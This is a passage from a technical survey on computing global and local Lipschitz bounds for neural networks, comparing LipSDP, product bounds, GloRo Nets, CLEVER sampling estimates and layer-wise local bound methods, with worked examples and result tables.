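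Take two inputs that differ by Δx. Let Δvᵢ be the resulting difference in the value that enters hidden neuron i, and Δzᵢ the difference in the value that leaves it. The slope of ReLU between any two points is between 0 and 1, so Δzᵢ is between 0 and Δvᵢ, and therefore Δzᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ) ≥ 0. For a network with one hidden layer, LipSDP looks for non-negative multipliers λᵢ and the smallest number ρ such that

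‖Δf‖² + 2 Σ λᵢ Δzᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ) ≤ ρ‖Δx‖²

for all vectors Δx and Δz. Because the sum is never negative whenever Δz comes from the actual network, ‖Δf‖ is at most √ρ·‖Δx‖, and √ρ is an upper bound on the global constant. The requirement amounts to saying that a certain matrix has no positive eigenvalues. Finding the smallest ρ under such a condition is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard solvers can solve to its global minimum.

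The network |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), whose product bound is 2, shows the gain. If x changes by Δ and the two neurons' outputs change by p and q, then p is between 0 and Δ while q is between 0 and −Δ. The two changes have opposite signs, so they cannot add up to more than Δ in size. With both multipliers equal to 1, the left-hand side of the LipSDP condition is

(p + q)² + 2p(Δ − p) + 2q(−Δ − q) = Δ² − (Δ − p + q)²,

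which never exceeds Δ². So ρ = 1 works, and LipSDP returns the true constant, 1.

Loop transformation, a technique that takes less computation, also gives the exact Lipschitz constant for |x|. It writes ReLU(v) as v/2 + |v|/2. The linear term contributes the norm of the matrix product W₂W₁, and only the absolute-value term needs the product of norms, so the bound is ½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖‖W₁‖. For |x|, this is 0 + 1 = 1. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* places the technique between the product bound and LipSDP.

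LipSDP has three variants. LipSDP-Neuron gives each neuron its own multiplier, which can offset a rescaling of that neuron's weights, so rescaling does not change the bound. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier per layer. It is faster but cannot offset the rescaling of individual neurons, so rescaling can inflate its bound too. LipSDP-Network adds constraints on pairs of neurons, and Fazlyab and colleagues presented it as the most accurate. But these constraints do not hold for ReLU, so the proof that it gives an upper bound fails. The constraints imply that if two neurons' inputs change by the same amount, their outputs do too. But if one neuron is active and the other's input is far below zero, raising both inputs by 1 raises only the first output. LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer do not use these constraints.

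LipSDP-Neuron took about 5 seconds to solve the program for one hidden layer of 500 units, and 12 minutes for 3,000 units. Fazlyab and colleagues also handled a network with 500 layers of 100 units in about 12 minutes, but only by splitting it into five-layer blocks and multiplying the blocks' bounds, which brings back the looseness of a product wherever two blocks meet. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* describes ECLipsE as breaking the large matrix condition into small ones and solving them layer by layer, so the computation grows only linearly with depth. A faster version replaces the solver with explicit formulas and gives somewhat looser bounds.

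These global methods ignore the biases, which do not appear in the LipSDP condition, so the bound of one million remains. With the same weights and a large positive bias on the second neuron, both neurons are active for some inputs and the slope there has magnitude one million, so a sound method that ignores biases cannot return a smaller bound. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) adds that the matrix condition is sufficient but not necessary, so even the best ρ does not generally give the true constant. When the inputs are restricted to a ball, the bound can take the biases into account, because some neurons then have a narrower range of slopes.

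It is hard to know how close LipSDP comes to the true constant in practice. Fazlyab and colleagues judged the true constants of their networks to be very close to ‖Wₙ…W₁‖, the norm of the product of the weight matrices, which they treated as a lower bound. But for a ReLU network, this norm can exceed the true constant. In the two-neuron example, the norm is one million and the true constant is 0.

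### Designing and training networks for the product bound

Kuang and colleagues also tried to prevent the looseness by adding the product bound, multiplied by a small constant, to the training loss and by choosing activations that never go flat. In their preferred design, each hidden value v produces both cos v and sin v. The squares of the two slopes always add up to 1, so a change in v always affects at least one of the outputs. The network needs no biases inside these activations, because a bias would only change the mixture of cos v and sin v, which the next layer's weights can already do. For one hidden layer whose first matrix W has full rank, they proved that the product bound is too large by a factor of at most √2 times the condition number of W.

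They tested the penalty on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and on Iris, a set of 150 flowers with four measurements each. The lower bounds below are the steepest slopes found by a search over the whole input space, so they bound the global constant, not the local ones.

| Dataset | Penalty | Product bound | Global lower bound | Product ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | No | 179.21 | 105.74 | 1.69 |
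| Iris | Yes | 5.84 | 5.84 | 1.00 |
| MNIST | No | 187.32 | 58.99 | 3.18 |
| MNIST | Yes | 5.69 | 5.18 | 1.10 |

On MNIST, the penalised network's upper bound is less than a tenth of the unpenalised network's lower bound. The penalty therefore made the function less steep as well as making the bound tighter. Test error was 1.41% with the penalty and 1.70% without it. Under a PGD attack of radius 0.5, the penalty reduced error from 13.04% to 4.90%. The singular values of each penalised weight matrix also clustered near the largest one, as the result for layers without activations would suggest. The penalty acts only on the largest singular value, so training can raise the smaller ones without increasing the penalty.

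The activation mattered less than the penalty in the deeper networks. Absolute value often gave the tightest bounds and the best fit, while ReLU gave the loosest bounds and the worst fit. Kuang and colleagues also found that enforcing a limit through a semidefinite bound restricted a ReLU network more than enforcing the same limit through the product bound restricted an absolute-value network. That comparison changes both the activation and the bound, so it does not show that the product bound is the better constraint for a given architecture.

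The later version of the paper tests autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a few numbers and then reconstruct it. All had an upper bound of at most 1. When they compressed MNIST images to 128 numbers, the cosine–sine network had the lowest test reconstruction error, 0.00336, and a lower bound of 0.68. A network that sorts each whole layer had a lower bound of 0.986, so its upper bound was almost exact, but its error was nearly twice as large, at 0.00646. A tight bound therefore does not guarantee a good fit. The other networks' low lower bounds may partly reflect a weak search, which used only three starting points.

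These autoencoder bounds do not apply directly to Euclidean perturbations. Each network learned its own measure of distance during training, and converting its bound to the Euclidean norm multiplies it by a condition number that the training did not limit. The classifiers' bounds are Euclidean, but Iris and MNIST are much easier than CIFAR-10, and the Iris test set has only 30 flowers. For the penalised MNIST classifier, the lower bound is 5.18, so no global method could reduce the upper bound of 5.69 by more than about 9%. A local bound could be lower if the classifier is less steep near a given image than at its steepest point.

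## Measurements of local lower bounds against the global upper bound

Leino and colleagues searched for steep slopes in small balls around test images and across the whole input space, to measure how much less steeply classifiers' outputs change near those images. They then compared the slopes they found with the product bound that their certifier uses.

### How the searches work

The local search begins with a random test image x₀. Let j be the class that the network predicts there, and let mᵢ(x) be the score of class j minus the score of a rival class i. The search looks for two points x₁ and x₂ in the ε-ball around x₀, and a rival class i, that make the slope

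|mᵢ(x₁) − mᵢ(x₂)| / ‖x₁ − x₂‖

as large as possible. The steps are:

1. Choose two random test images as the starting values of x₁ and x₂.
2. Compute the slope for every rival class and keep the largest.
3. Move both points to increase that slope, using Adam, a gradient method that adapts its step size for each coordinate.
4. If a point x is now outside the ball, replace it with the nearest point of the ball, x₀ + ε(x − x₀)/‖x − x₀‖.
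5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until Adam has taken 5,000 steps, and record the slope.
6. Do all of this for 100 random choices of x₀ and average the results.

Test images are usually much farther apart than ε, so the first projection typically puts both points on the surface of the ball. The paper's main text describes the result as a mean over balls around "each of the test points", but the appendix gives the number of test points as 100, which is 1% of the test set for CIFAR-10.

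The global search takes 7,500 steps from each of 100 random pairs of test images, without confining the points to a ball or projecting them back into one. Its result is the largest slope found from any pair. Class j is the class the network predicts at x₁.

ReLU and MinMax networks are piecewise linear, so the gradient is constant within each piece. If the optimiser moves a single point to maximise the length of the gradient there, a small step usually leaves that length unchanged and gives no direction for the next step. The slope between two points changes with small steps, even within one piece, because it depends on how closely the line between them follows the steepest direction.

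### The bounds

Leino and colleagues ran the searches on GloRo Nets with MinMax activations and on networks trained in the standard way. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small colour photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset and radius | Training | Global upper bound | Global lower bound | Mean local lower bound | Tightness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.58 | Standard | 54,000 | 140 | 17.1 | 0.03% |
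| MNIST, 1.58 | GloRo | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 35% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Standard | 12,000,000 | 1,100 | 96.2 | 0.0008% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | GloRo | 15.8 | 11.0 | 3.7 | 23% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | Standard | 22,000,000 | 360 | 40.7 | 0.0002% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | GloRo | 12.5 | 5.9 | 0.8 | 6% |

Under the product bound, a prediction by the standard CIFAR-10 network needs a lead of about 1.7 million to be certified. No prediction had a lead that large, so the network's VRA was 0%.

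The GloRo Net's product bound is about 760,000 times smaller than the standard network's. The steepest slope found anywhere is 100 times smaller, and the mean local slope is 26 times smaller. The ratio is higher because the upper bound fell much more than the slopes did. Alone, the smaller slopes near the test images would have lowered the ratio.

### Splitting the ratio

The global lower bound makes it possible to split the tightness ratio into two factors:

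local lower / global upper = (local lower / global lower) × (global lower / global upper).

The first factor compares slopes near the test images with the steepest slope found anywhere, so it is low if the network is much steeper elsewhere. The second is low if the product bound overstates the global constant. Either can also be low because a search missed steeper slopes.

| Dataset | Training | Local lower ÷ global lower | Global lower ÷ global upper |
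|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 12% | 0.3% |
| MNIST | GloRo | 42% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 9% | 0.009% |
| CIFAR-10 | GloRo | 34% | 70% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Standard | 11% | 0.002% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | GloRo | 14% | 47% |

In the standard CIFAR-10 network, the product bound is about 125,000 times the mean local slope. It is about 11,000 times the steepest slope found, which is about 11 times the mean. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the looseness of the product bound, for the reasons that Kuang and colleagues isolated in small networks.

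The corresponding gap in the CIFAR-10 GloRo Net is a factor of 4.3. The product bound contributes a factor of 1.4 and the difference between global and local slopes a factor of 3.0, so the difference in slopes seems to matter more here. If so, a better global method could not help much, because no sound global bound can be below 11.0, while a local bound might be much lower near many images.

### How much of the split is certain

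The most certain result of this analysis is the limit on how loose the GloRo Nets' product bounds can be. A better search could only raise the global lower bound, so the CIFAR-10 product bound is at most 15.8/11.0, or 1.44, times the true global constant. The ratio is at most 1.21 for MNIST and 2.1 for Tiny-ImageNet.

The evidence for uneven steepness is weaker. The mean local constant of the CIFAR-10 GloRo Net could be anywhere from 3.7 to 15.8, and the global constant from 11.0 to 15.8. The ratio of the mean local constant to the global constant could therefore be anywhere from 23% to 100%.

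For the standard network, neither factor is certain. Its global constant could be anywhere from 1,100 to 12 million, and the search might have missed a very steep region. Results from a smaller network give some reason to attribute the gap to the product bound. Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, trained an MNIST network with two hidden layers and removed 95% of its weights. They measured perturbations by the largest change to any pixel and considered only the score for the digit 8. The steepest gradient among 50,000 random points was 84.2, their best provable upper bound was 88.3, and the product bound was 691.5. The product bound was therefore at least 7.8 times too large, while the steepest sampled gradient was at least 95% of the true constant. But sampling may work less well on the larger, unpruned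 networks that Leino and colleagues tested.

There are several other reasons to treat the split with caution:

The GloRo Nets' product bounds look looser as the input dimension grows, from 784 values per image on MNIST to 3,072 on CIFAR-10 and 12,288 on Tiny-ImageNet. But Leino and colleagues point out that the search for lower bounds also becomes harder. They also suggest that using fewer power iterations during training may have loosened the bounds on the larger datasets. According to their list of settings, this could be true of their ReLU networks, which used ten iterations per update on MNIST and as few as one on Tiny-ImageNet, but not of the MinMax networks, which used five on every dataset.

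The global figure is the largest result from 100 runs, while the local figure is an average of 100 results. Even if a network were equally steep everywhere, if each run found a random fraction of the true slope, the largest result would exceed the average and the network would appear uneven. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, also warn that an average gradient norm can be much smaller than the largest one and cannot by itself support claims about the Lipschitz constant.

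Leino and colleagues report only the mean of the local slopes. If 90 images had a local slope of 2.9 and ten had one of 10.9, the mean would be 3.7, the same as if all 100 had a slope of 3.7. But for the ten images with a slope of 10.9, a local bound would barely improve on the global bound.

Those ten could well be the images that need a tighter bound. Khromov and Singh trained a ReLU classifier on two-dimensional points from three overlapping classes and computed the gradient norm at a million points covering the input square. The slopes were steepest near the decision boundary. Images that a global bound fails to certify have small leads, so many of them are probably near a boundary too. If GloRo Nets behave the same way, the mean over all test images understates the steepness at the images where a tighter bound would matter. But GloRo Nets may behave differently, because their loss penalises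 steepness everywhere and the toy network had no Lipschitz training.

The global search can use whichever pair of classes has the steepest margin, while each local search must use the class predicted at its own image. If some margins were steeper than others, the mean local slope would therefore be lower than the global one even if each margin had the same slope everywhere. A local bound would not help with this part of the gap, since a GloRo Net can already use a separate global bound for each pair of classes.

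Enlarging the ball can raise a local constant but never lower it, and the global constant stays the same. The MNIST radius is 11 times the radius for the other two datasets, so some of the difference between 35% on MNIST and 23% on CIFAR-10 may come from MNIST's larger balls.

### A higher ratio does not mean a better network

The appendix to the GloRo paper also gives bounds for GloRo Nets with ReLU activations. Leino and colleagues trained two such networks per dataset, one with each of their losses. They do not state which one the bounds are for, so the table gives the VRA of both.

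| Dataset | Activation | Global upper bound | Global lower bound | Mean local lower bound | Tightness ratio | VRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ReLU | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 66% | 50.1% or 51.9% |
| MNIST | MinMax | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 35% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 18.9 | 11.4 | 6.2 | 33% | 49.3% or 51.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | MinMax | 15.8 | 11.0 | 3.7 | 23% | 58.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ReLU | 7.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 19% | 13.2% or 15.6% |
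| Tiny-ImageNet | MinMax | 12.5 | 5.9 | 0.8 | 6% | 22.4% |

On all three datasets, the ReLU network has the higher tightness ratio and the MinMax network has the higher VRA. The ReLU network's ratio is nearly twice as high as the MinMax network's on MNIST and three times as high on Tiny-ImageNet. Leino and colleagues describe the bounds of the two types as fairly similar in size and tightness, which fits the global bounds better than it fits the tightness ratios.

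The ratio cannot rank networks because it does not measure accuracy or the size of the leads. A linear classifier with two classes, for example, has the same slope everywhere and an exact product bound, so its ratio is 1 even if it classifies no better than chance. The global bound cannot rank networks either. On Tiny-ImageNet, the ReLU network has a smaller global bound and a higher ratio than the MinMax network, but its VRA is at least 6.8 percentage points lower. The MinMax network evidently has larger leads relative to its steepness.

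A low ratio also does not imply that a tighter bound could certify many more images. The Tiny-ImageNet MinMax network has the lowest ratio in the table, but its PGD accuracy is only 9.9 points above its VRA. The difference is at least 15 points for the MNIST ReLU network, which has the highest ratio. This comparison is rough because the datasets differ in radius and difficulty, but it does not support using the ratio to predict how many more images a tighter bound could certify.

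In the ReLU networks for CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, uneven steepness and the apparent looseness of the product bound contribute about equally to the gap between the local slopes and the global upper bound. On CIFAR-10, the local slopes are 54% of the global lower bound, which is 60% of the upper bound. On Tiny-ImageNet, the figures are 45% and 43%. The finding that unevenness dominates therefore applies mainly to the MinMax networks.

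### Estimating the steepest slope from random samples

An alternative to optimisation is to sample gradients at random and extrapolate to the largest. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEVER, which does this for the margin between the predicted class and a chosen rival. CLEVER draws 1,024 random points from a ball around the image, computes the length of the margin's gradient at each, and records the largest. It does this for 500 batches, computing 512,000 gradients in total and keeping the maximum from each batch.

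Extreme value theory describes how such maxima behave. If the maximum of many independent samples, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable distribution, that distribution must belong to one of three families. Gradient lengths in the ball cannot exceed the local Lipschitz constant, so Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family, which has a finite upper limit a:

P(maximum ≤ y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)ᶜ) for y < a.

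They choose the values of a, b and c that make the 500 maxima most likely, and use a to estimate the local constant. The CLEVER score is the lead divided by a, capped at the radius of the ball, which they set to 5. The score estimates how far an attacker would have to move the image to reach the rival class. Because a is extrapolated, it can be above or below the true constant.

For almost all images, a statistical test did not reject the reverse Weibull distribution at the 5% level. This supports the choice of family but does not show that the estimate *a* is accurate. The test uses only the sampled maxima, which are unaffected by any steep region that no sample reached. Such regions are easy to miss in high dimensions. In a ball with 3,072 dimensions, the chance that a uniformly random point lies within 99% of the radius from the centre is 0.99³⁰⁷², or about 4 in 10¹⁴. Almost all the samples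 for a CIFAR-10 image therefore lie near the surface of the ball, far from the image at its centre.

An attack can show that an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant is too low. If an attack reaches the rival class by moving the image a distance δ, the margin falls from its original value to zero or less, so the true constant is at least the original margin divided by δ. If the CLEVER score is above δ, the estimate a must therefore be below the true constant. Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER scores with the distances found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class. They used 100 test images and three networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and chose the wrong class in different ways. The score was too high for at most 4% of images on MobileNet and ResNet-50. On Inception-v3 it was too high for 15% when the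 target was the runner-up class and for 25% when it was the least likely class.

Weng and colleagues note that the errors on Inception-v3 were fairly small, but the error was larger on a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer. With the runner-up class as the target, that network's average CLEVER score was 0.599, but the attack succeeded at an average distance of 0.262. Using the score as a certified radius would therefore have produced false certificates. CLEVER may still be useful as a measure of typical robustness, and its average was below the attack's average in most of their tests.

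They also tried an older method by Wood and Zhang, which extrapolates from the slopes between random pairs of points. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with the least likely class as the target, this method's average score was 2.630, compared with 0.156 for CLEVER and 0.836 for the attack. Random pairs greatly underestimate steepness because their directions rarely match the gradient. In 3,072 dimensions, the slope along a random direction is typically about 1/55 of the steepest slope. The search by Leino and colleagues also uses pairs, but its optimiser can align them with the steepest direction.

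### Hidden steepness

The staircase of rounded inputs that Goodfellow used against CLEVER is a case of gradient masking, in which the computed gradients give no useful information about how the output changes. Goodfellow's paper adds that masking can happen by accident, for example when a sigmoid unit is so close to its limit that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. CLEVER does not detect masking, so a user with a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

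Rounding causes another difficulty. A function computed on a digital computer changes in small jumps, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant in the strict sense unless it is constant. If a search moves pairs of points too close together, rounding errors in the scores may inflate the slope between them, and the measured slope may exceed the Lipschitz constant of the network in exact arithmetic.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that CLEVER is for developers who know how their network processes its inputs. If the network rounds its input, they apply the rounding when computing the class scores but ignore it when computing the gradient. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two transformations that hide gradients, using 100 images. The table gives the mean CLEVER scores.

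| Input transformation | Runner-up class as target | Random class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| Reducing colours from 8 to 3 bits | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| JPEG compression | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |

The transformations did not raise the scores, so the correction removed the false robustness that Goodfellow had predicted. Weng and colleagues concluded that their results remedy the concern, but they do so only for known transformations. Goodfellow had already allowed that a user who knew about the staircase could remove it, and the correction does not help with unknown steep regions.

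Gradient masking is less dangerous for the tightness ratio than for CLEVER. If it hides steep slopes from the local search, the ratio comes out too low and local bounds look more promising than they are. This does not produce a false certificate, because the certifier still uses the product bound.

### Measurements on other networks

Khromov and Singh measured much larger networks than Leino and colleagues did, but they computed the largest gradient norm at the data points without searching the balls around them, and they treated all the network's outputs as one vector instead of using margins. Their networks also had no Lipschitz training. Their figures are therefore better evidence about the product bound than about local steepness near individual images.

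For ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, the product bound was about 10²⁷ times the lower bound before training and about 10⁴⁰ times after. Khromov and Singh computed the lower bound on a sample of 200,000 images, because using all 1.2 million would take almost as much computation as training the network.

They checked whether the lower bound had missed much steeper slopes elsewhere in the input space. For ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same type, they took the 1,000 images with the largest gradient norms and computed the norms at a million mixtures of these images. The norms rose by less than a factor of two. On CIFAR-10, adversarial changes to the training images raised the lower bound only marginally. In the two-dimensional example, where they could sample the input square densely, the steepest slope was 135.8 at a training point and 144.2 at any sampled point, while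 the product bound was 389.1.

Khromov and Singh conclude that the true constant over the region where realistic data lie is much closer to the lower bound than to the product bound. Their evidence is good, at least for networks with standard training. It does not rule out much steeper slopes in parts of the input space far from any realistic image, but only a global bound would have to cover those parts.

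A small MNIST network shows less unevenness than the standard networks of Leino and colleagues. In *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020) sampled 50,000 gradients of a network with one hidden layer of 500 units, again measuring perturbations by the largest change to any pixel. The largest gradient norm was 9.69 in a large region used to represent the whole input space and 8.20 in a ball around a single input, so the local value was 85% of the global one. Their best provable upper bound on the global constant was 14.56. The true local constant is therefore at least 56% of the true global constant, and the two could be equal. The evidence for unevenness is slight even though the network had no GloRo training, but one input and one shallow network cannot show what is typical.

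In 2026, Kuang and colleagues brought the global bounds of their penalised MNIST classifier even closer together than those of the MNIST GloRo Net. However, they did not repeat the local part of the GloRo test, which searches near individual test images.

The test would need a different denominator for some current architectures, because they have no finite global Lipschitz bound. Khromov and Singh report only lower bounds for the vision transformer, an image classifier built from attention layers. A standard attention layer multiplies quantities that each depend on the input, so its slope can grow without limit as the input grows. A comparable ratio would require either restricting the inputs, for example to images with pixel values between 0 and 1, or using a form of attention with a finite Lipschitz constant.

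## Computations of provable local bounds on finished networks

Most methods for computing a proven upper bound on the local constant follow the same three steps and differ mainly in how much work they do in the last one.

### The shared recipe

The first step is to bound the input of every neuron over the ball of radius ε around the image x₀. A neuron in the first layer receives w·x + b, which changes by at most ε‖w‖ from its value at x₀. The method then passes these ranges forward to bound the inputs of later layers. Latorre and colleagues note that the simplest way of doing this takes about as much computation as a forward pass.

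The second step finds the range of slopes each activation can take. A ReLU has slope 1 if its input stays positive and 0 if it stays negative. If the input can change sign, the method allows any slope from 0 to 1. Bounds on the input also narrow the range for smooth activations. The slope of tanh can be anything up to 1, but for inputs between 1 and 2 it is between 0.07 and 0.42. Errors in these ranges affect the final bound. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove that the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, although earlier work had given its Lipschitz constant as 1.

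The third step bounds the norm of the network's Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives, over all remaining combinations of slopes. The true Jacobian at each point in the ball comes from one of these combinations, so the largest norm among them is at least the local constant. ReLU has no single slope at zero, so the methods allow both 0 and 1 there. Chen and colleagues proved that the resulting maximum is still a valid Lipschitz constant on any convex region, such as a ball.

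A network with two hidden neurons illustrates the recipe:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ + 10) − 10.

In the ball of radius 1 around the origin, x₂ + 10 is between 9 and 11, so the second neuron has slope 1. The first neuron's input can have either sign, so its slope s is between 0 and 1 and the gradient is (s, 1 − s). In this ball f is the larger of x₁ and x₂, so its gradient is (1, 0) or (0, 1) and the local constant is 1. Where x₂ is below −10, the second neuron has slope 0 and the gradient can be (1, −1), so the global constant is √2 (about 1.41). The product bound is 2.29.

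### How the bound depends on the radius

As the ball shrinks, each neuron's range narrows to its value at x₀. Unless some ReLU has an input of exactly zero at x₀, no ReLU can switch once the ball is small enough. The network then has only one Jacobian on the ball, and a method that computes its norm exactly returns the norm of the gradient at x₀. As the ball grows, more neurons can switch. Once every activation can take its full range of slopes, the local bound equals the method's global bound.

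*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* shows this for three networks with random weights, five inputs and 128 neurons per layer. The networks use leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero. The table gives the bounds from the method's most accurate version.

| Radius of the ball | 5 layers | 30 layers | 60 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 1.8 × 10⁶ | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
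| 1 | 9.2 | 9.4 × 10⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1/5 | 1.6 | 8.5 × 10⁴ | 9.3 × 10¹¹ |
| 1/25 | 0.95 | 0.0090 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1/125 | 0.30 | 0.0021 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1/625 | 0.235 | 0.0022 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1/3125 | 0.235 | 0.0015 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| *Gradient norm at the centre* | 0.235 | 0.0015 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| *Product bound* | 67 | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ | 4.3 × 10²¹ |

The gradient norm at the centre is a lower bound on the local constant, so the local bound is essentially exact wherever it agrees with the gradient norm. In the 30-layer network, the bound falls by a factor of about nine million as the radius shrinks from 1/5 to 1/25. Narrow ranges in the early layers keep the later ranges narrow, so many neurons become fixed at about the same radius. The bound rises slightly between 1/125 and 1/625, although the true local constant cannot increase as the radius shrinks. This is harmless because a bound proven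 for a larger ball also holds in any smaller ball with the same centre, so the user can keep the lower number.

This dependence on the radius makes it harder to find the largest certified radius. With a global bound K, one divides the lead by K. A local bound holds only inside the ball for which it was computed, and the quotient may lie outside that ball. Take the margin

m(x) = 2 − ReLU(x + 1) − 3·ReLU(x − 0.5)

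at x = 0, where the lead is 1. For any ε below 0.5, the second neuron stays off and the local constant is 1. Dividing the lead by this constant gives 1, but the margin reaches zero at x = 0.625, so a certificate of radius 1 would be false. From ε = 0.5 upwards the second neuron can switch on, the constant rises to 4, and the lead required is at least 2. Local constants can therefore certify any radius below 0.5, while the global constant of 4 certifies only radii below 0.25.

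One must therefore find the largest ε that satisfies m(x) > ε·K(ε), where K(ε) is the bound for the ball of radius ε. If K(ε) never falls as ε grows, the right-hand side increases with ε, and bisection can locate the crossing point by repeatedly testing the midpoint of an interval and keeping the half that contains it. Each test requires a new bound. Measuring VRA at a fixed ε requires only one bound per margin at that radius.

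### Bounding the entries of the Jacobian

The fastest versions of the third step compute a lower and an upper limit for each partial derivative. Fast-Lip, published in 2018 by the CLEVER researchers, passes these limits through a ReLU network according to whether each neuron is always on, always off or uncertain. It consists mostly of matrix multiplications, and its developers ran it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with thousands of neurons. In the two-neuron example, both partial derivatives are between 0 and 1, so the bound on the gradient's length is √2. The true local constant is 1, because the two derivatives, s and 1 − s, always sum to 1. Bounding them separately ignores this relationship, and the resulting overestimate can grow with the number of inputs.

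RecurJac (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gets tighter bounds by analysing compositions of layers. Suppose an uncertain neuron h feeds two always-on neurons, each with weight 1, and the output is their difference. Bounding the two neurons' derivatives separately and then subtracting gives a range from −1 to 1. Combining the outer layers first gives h a coefficient of 1 − 1 = 0, so the derivative is exactly 0.

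The chain rule multiplies uncertain slopes by uncertain derivatives. Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, enclose each product between two linear functions instead of fixed limits. Passing these functions through the network preserves more of the connections between entries. They also use branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and bounds each one. In the two-neuron example, cutting the ball along the line x₁ = x₂ leaves two halves with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both gradients have length 1, so the split recovers the exact local constant. But each further uncertain neuron can double the number of cases, so the user has to decide how much to split.

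The row-and-column deletion of Huang and colleagues is another cheap version of the recipe, designed for use during training.

### Local semidefinite programs

Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, adapted LipSDP to a limited region. The global version assumes only that each activation's slope is between 0 and 1. They first enclose each activation between two straight lines to find the range of every neuron's input, then use the slope limits α and β that follow from it. If a neuron's input changes by Δv and its output by Δz, these limits imply

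(Δz − αΔv)(βΔv − Δz) ≥ 0.

A neuron that cannot switch has α = β, so Δz = αΔv. The program then finds the smallest bound it can prove from these conditions on all the neurons together.

For the two-neuron example, let p be the change in the first neuron's output. The second neuron passes on Δx₂ unchanged. With a multiplier of 1 for the first neuron, the left-hand side of the LipSDP condition is

(p + Δx₂)² + 2p(Δx₁ − Δx₂ − p) = Δx₁² + Δx₂² − (Δx₁ − p)².

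This never exceeds ‖Δx‖², so the program certifies the exact local constant of 1 without splitting the ball.

Hashemi and colleagues tested the method on an MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 100, 50 and 50 neurons, trained for robustness with a linear-programming method. For one image, bisection gave a local bound of 6.75 and a certified radius of 0.0589, measured by the largest change to any pixel. This radius is 2.1 times the 0.0277 obtained from the global bound of 14.3764. That global bound is much stronger than a product bound, so the result is fairly good evidence that using a local bound helps, though for only one image.

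The gain does not carry over to Euclidean perturbations. The bounds are Euclidean, and the calculation divides by √784 = 28 to convert them to a limit on each pixel. In the Euclidean norm, the global bound certifies a radius of 0.775. The local bound holds only where no pixel changes by more than 0.0589, so the largest Euclidean ball inside that region has a radius of 0.0589. Improving on 0.775 would require a new local bound over a much larger region, and that bound would be closer to the global one.

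Hashemi and colleagues also compared several methods on a random ReLU network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Their bounds were tighter than those from Fast-Lip and LipLP, a linear-programming method. On random tanh networks of various sizes, the ratio of the local bound to the global bound approached 1 as the region grew.

### Solving the program layer by layer

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* adapts ECLipsE's layer-by-layer computation to a ball of inputs. At each layer, it bounds the Lipschitz constant of the map from the network's input to each neuron and multiplies that bound by the ball's radius to get the neuron's range. It then uses these ranges to narrow the bounds on the activation function's slopes, solves a small optimisation problem for the layer's multipliers and passes a matrix summarising the result to the next layer.

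The method has three versions. The most accurate gives each neuron its own multiplier, and a faster one uses a single multiplier per layer. The third replaces the solver with explicit formulas, which requires extending every slope range to include zero, even for a neuron whose slope is known exactly. This version may not converge to the gradient norm as the ball shrinks. On the five-layer network in the table above, it gave 10.3 at radius 1/3125, where the most accurate version gave the exact value of 0.235.

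The largest networks in the tests had 70 layers of 120 neurons, with random weights and only five inputs. On a laptop, one local bound took 24 minutes with the most accurate version, 6 minutes with the faster one and 3.4 seconds with the explicit formulas. At those speeds, one bound for each of 10,000 test images would take 166 days, 41 days and 9.5 hours. The CIFAR-10 GloRo Net certified 10,000 images in 0.4 seconds, but it had a different architecture and ran under different conditions.

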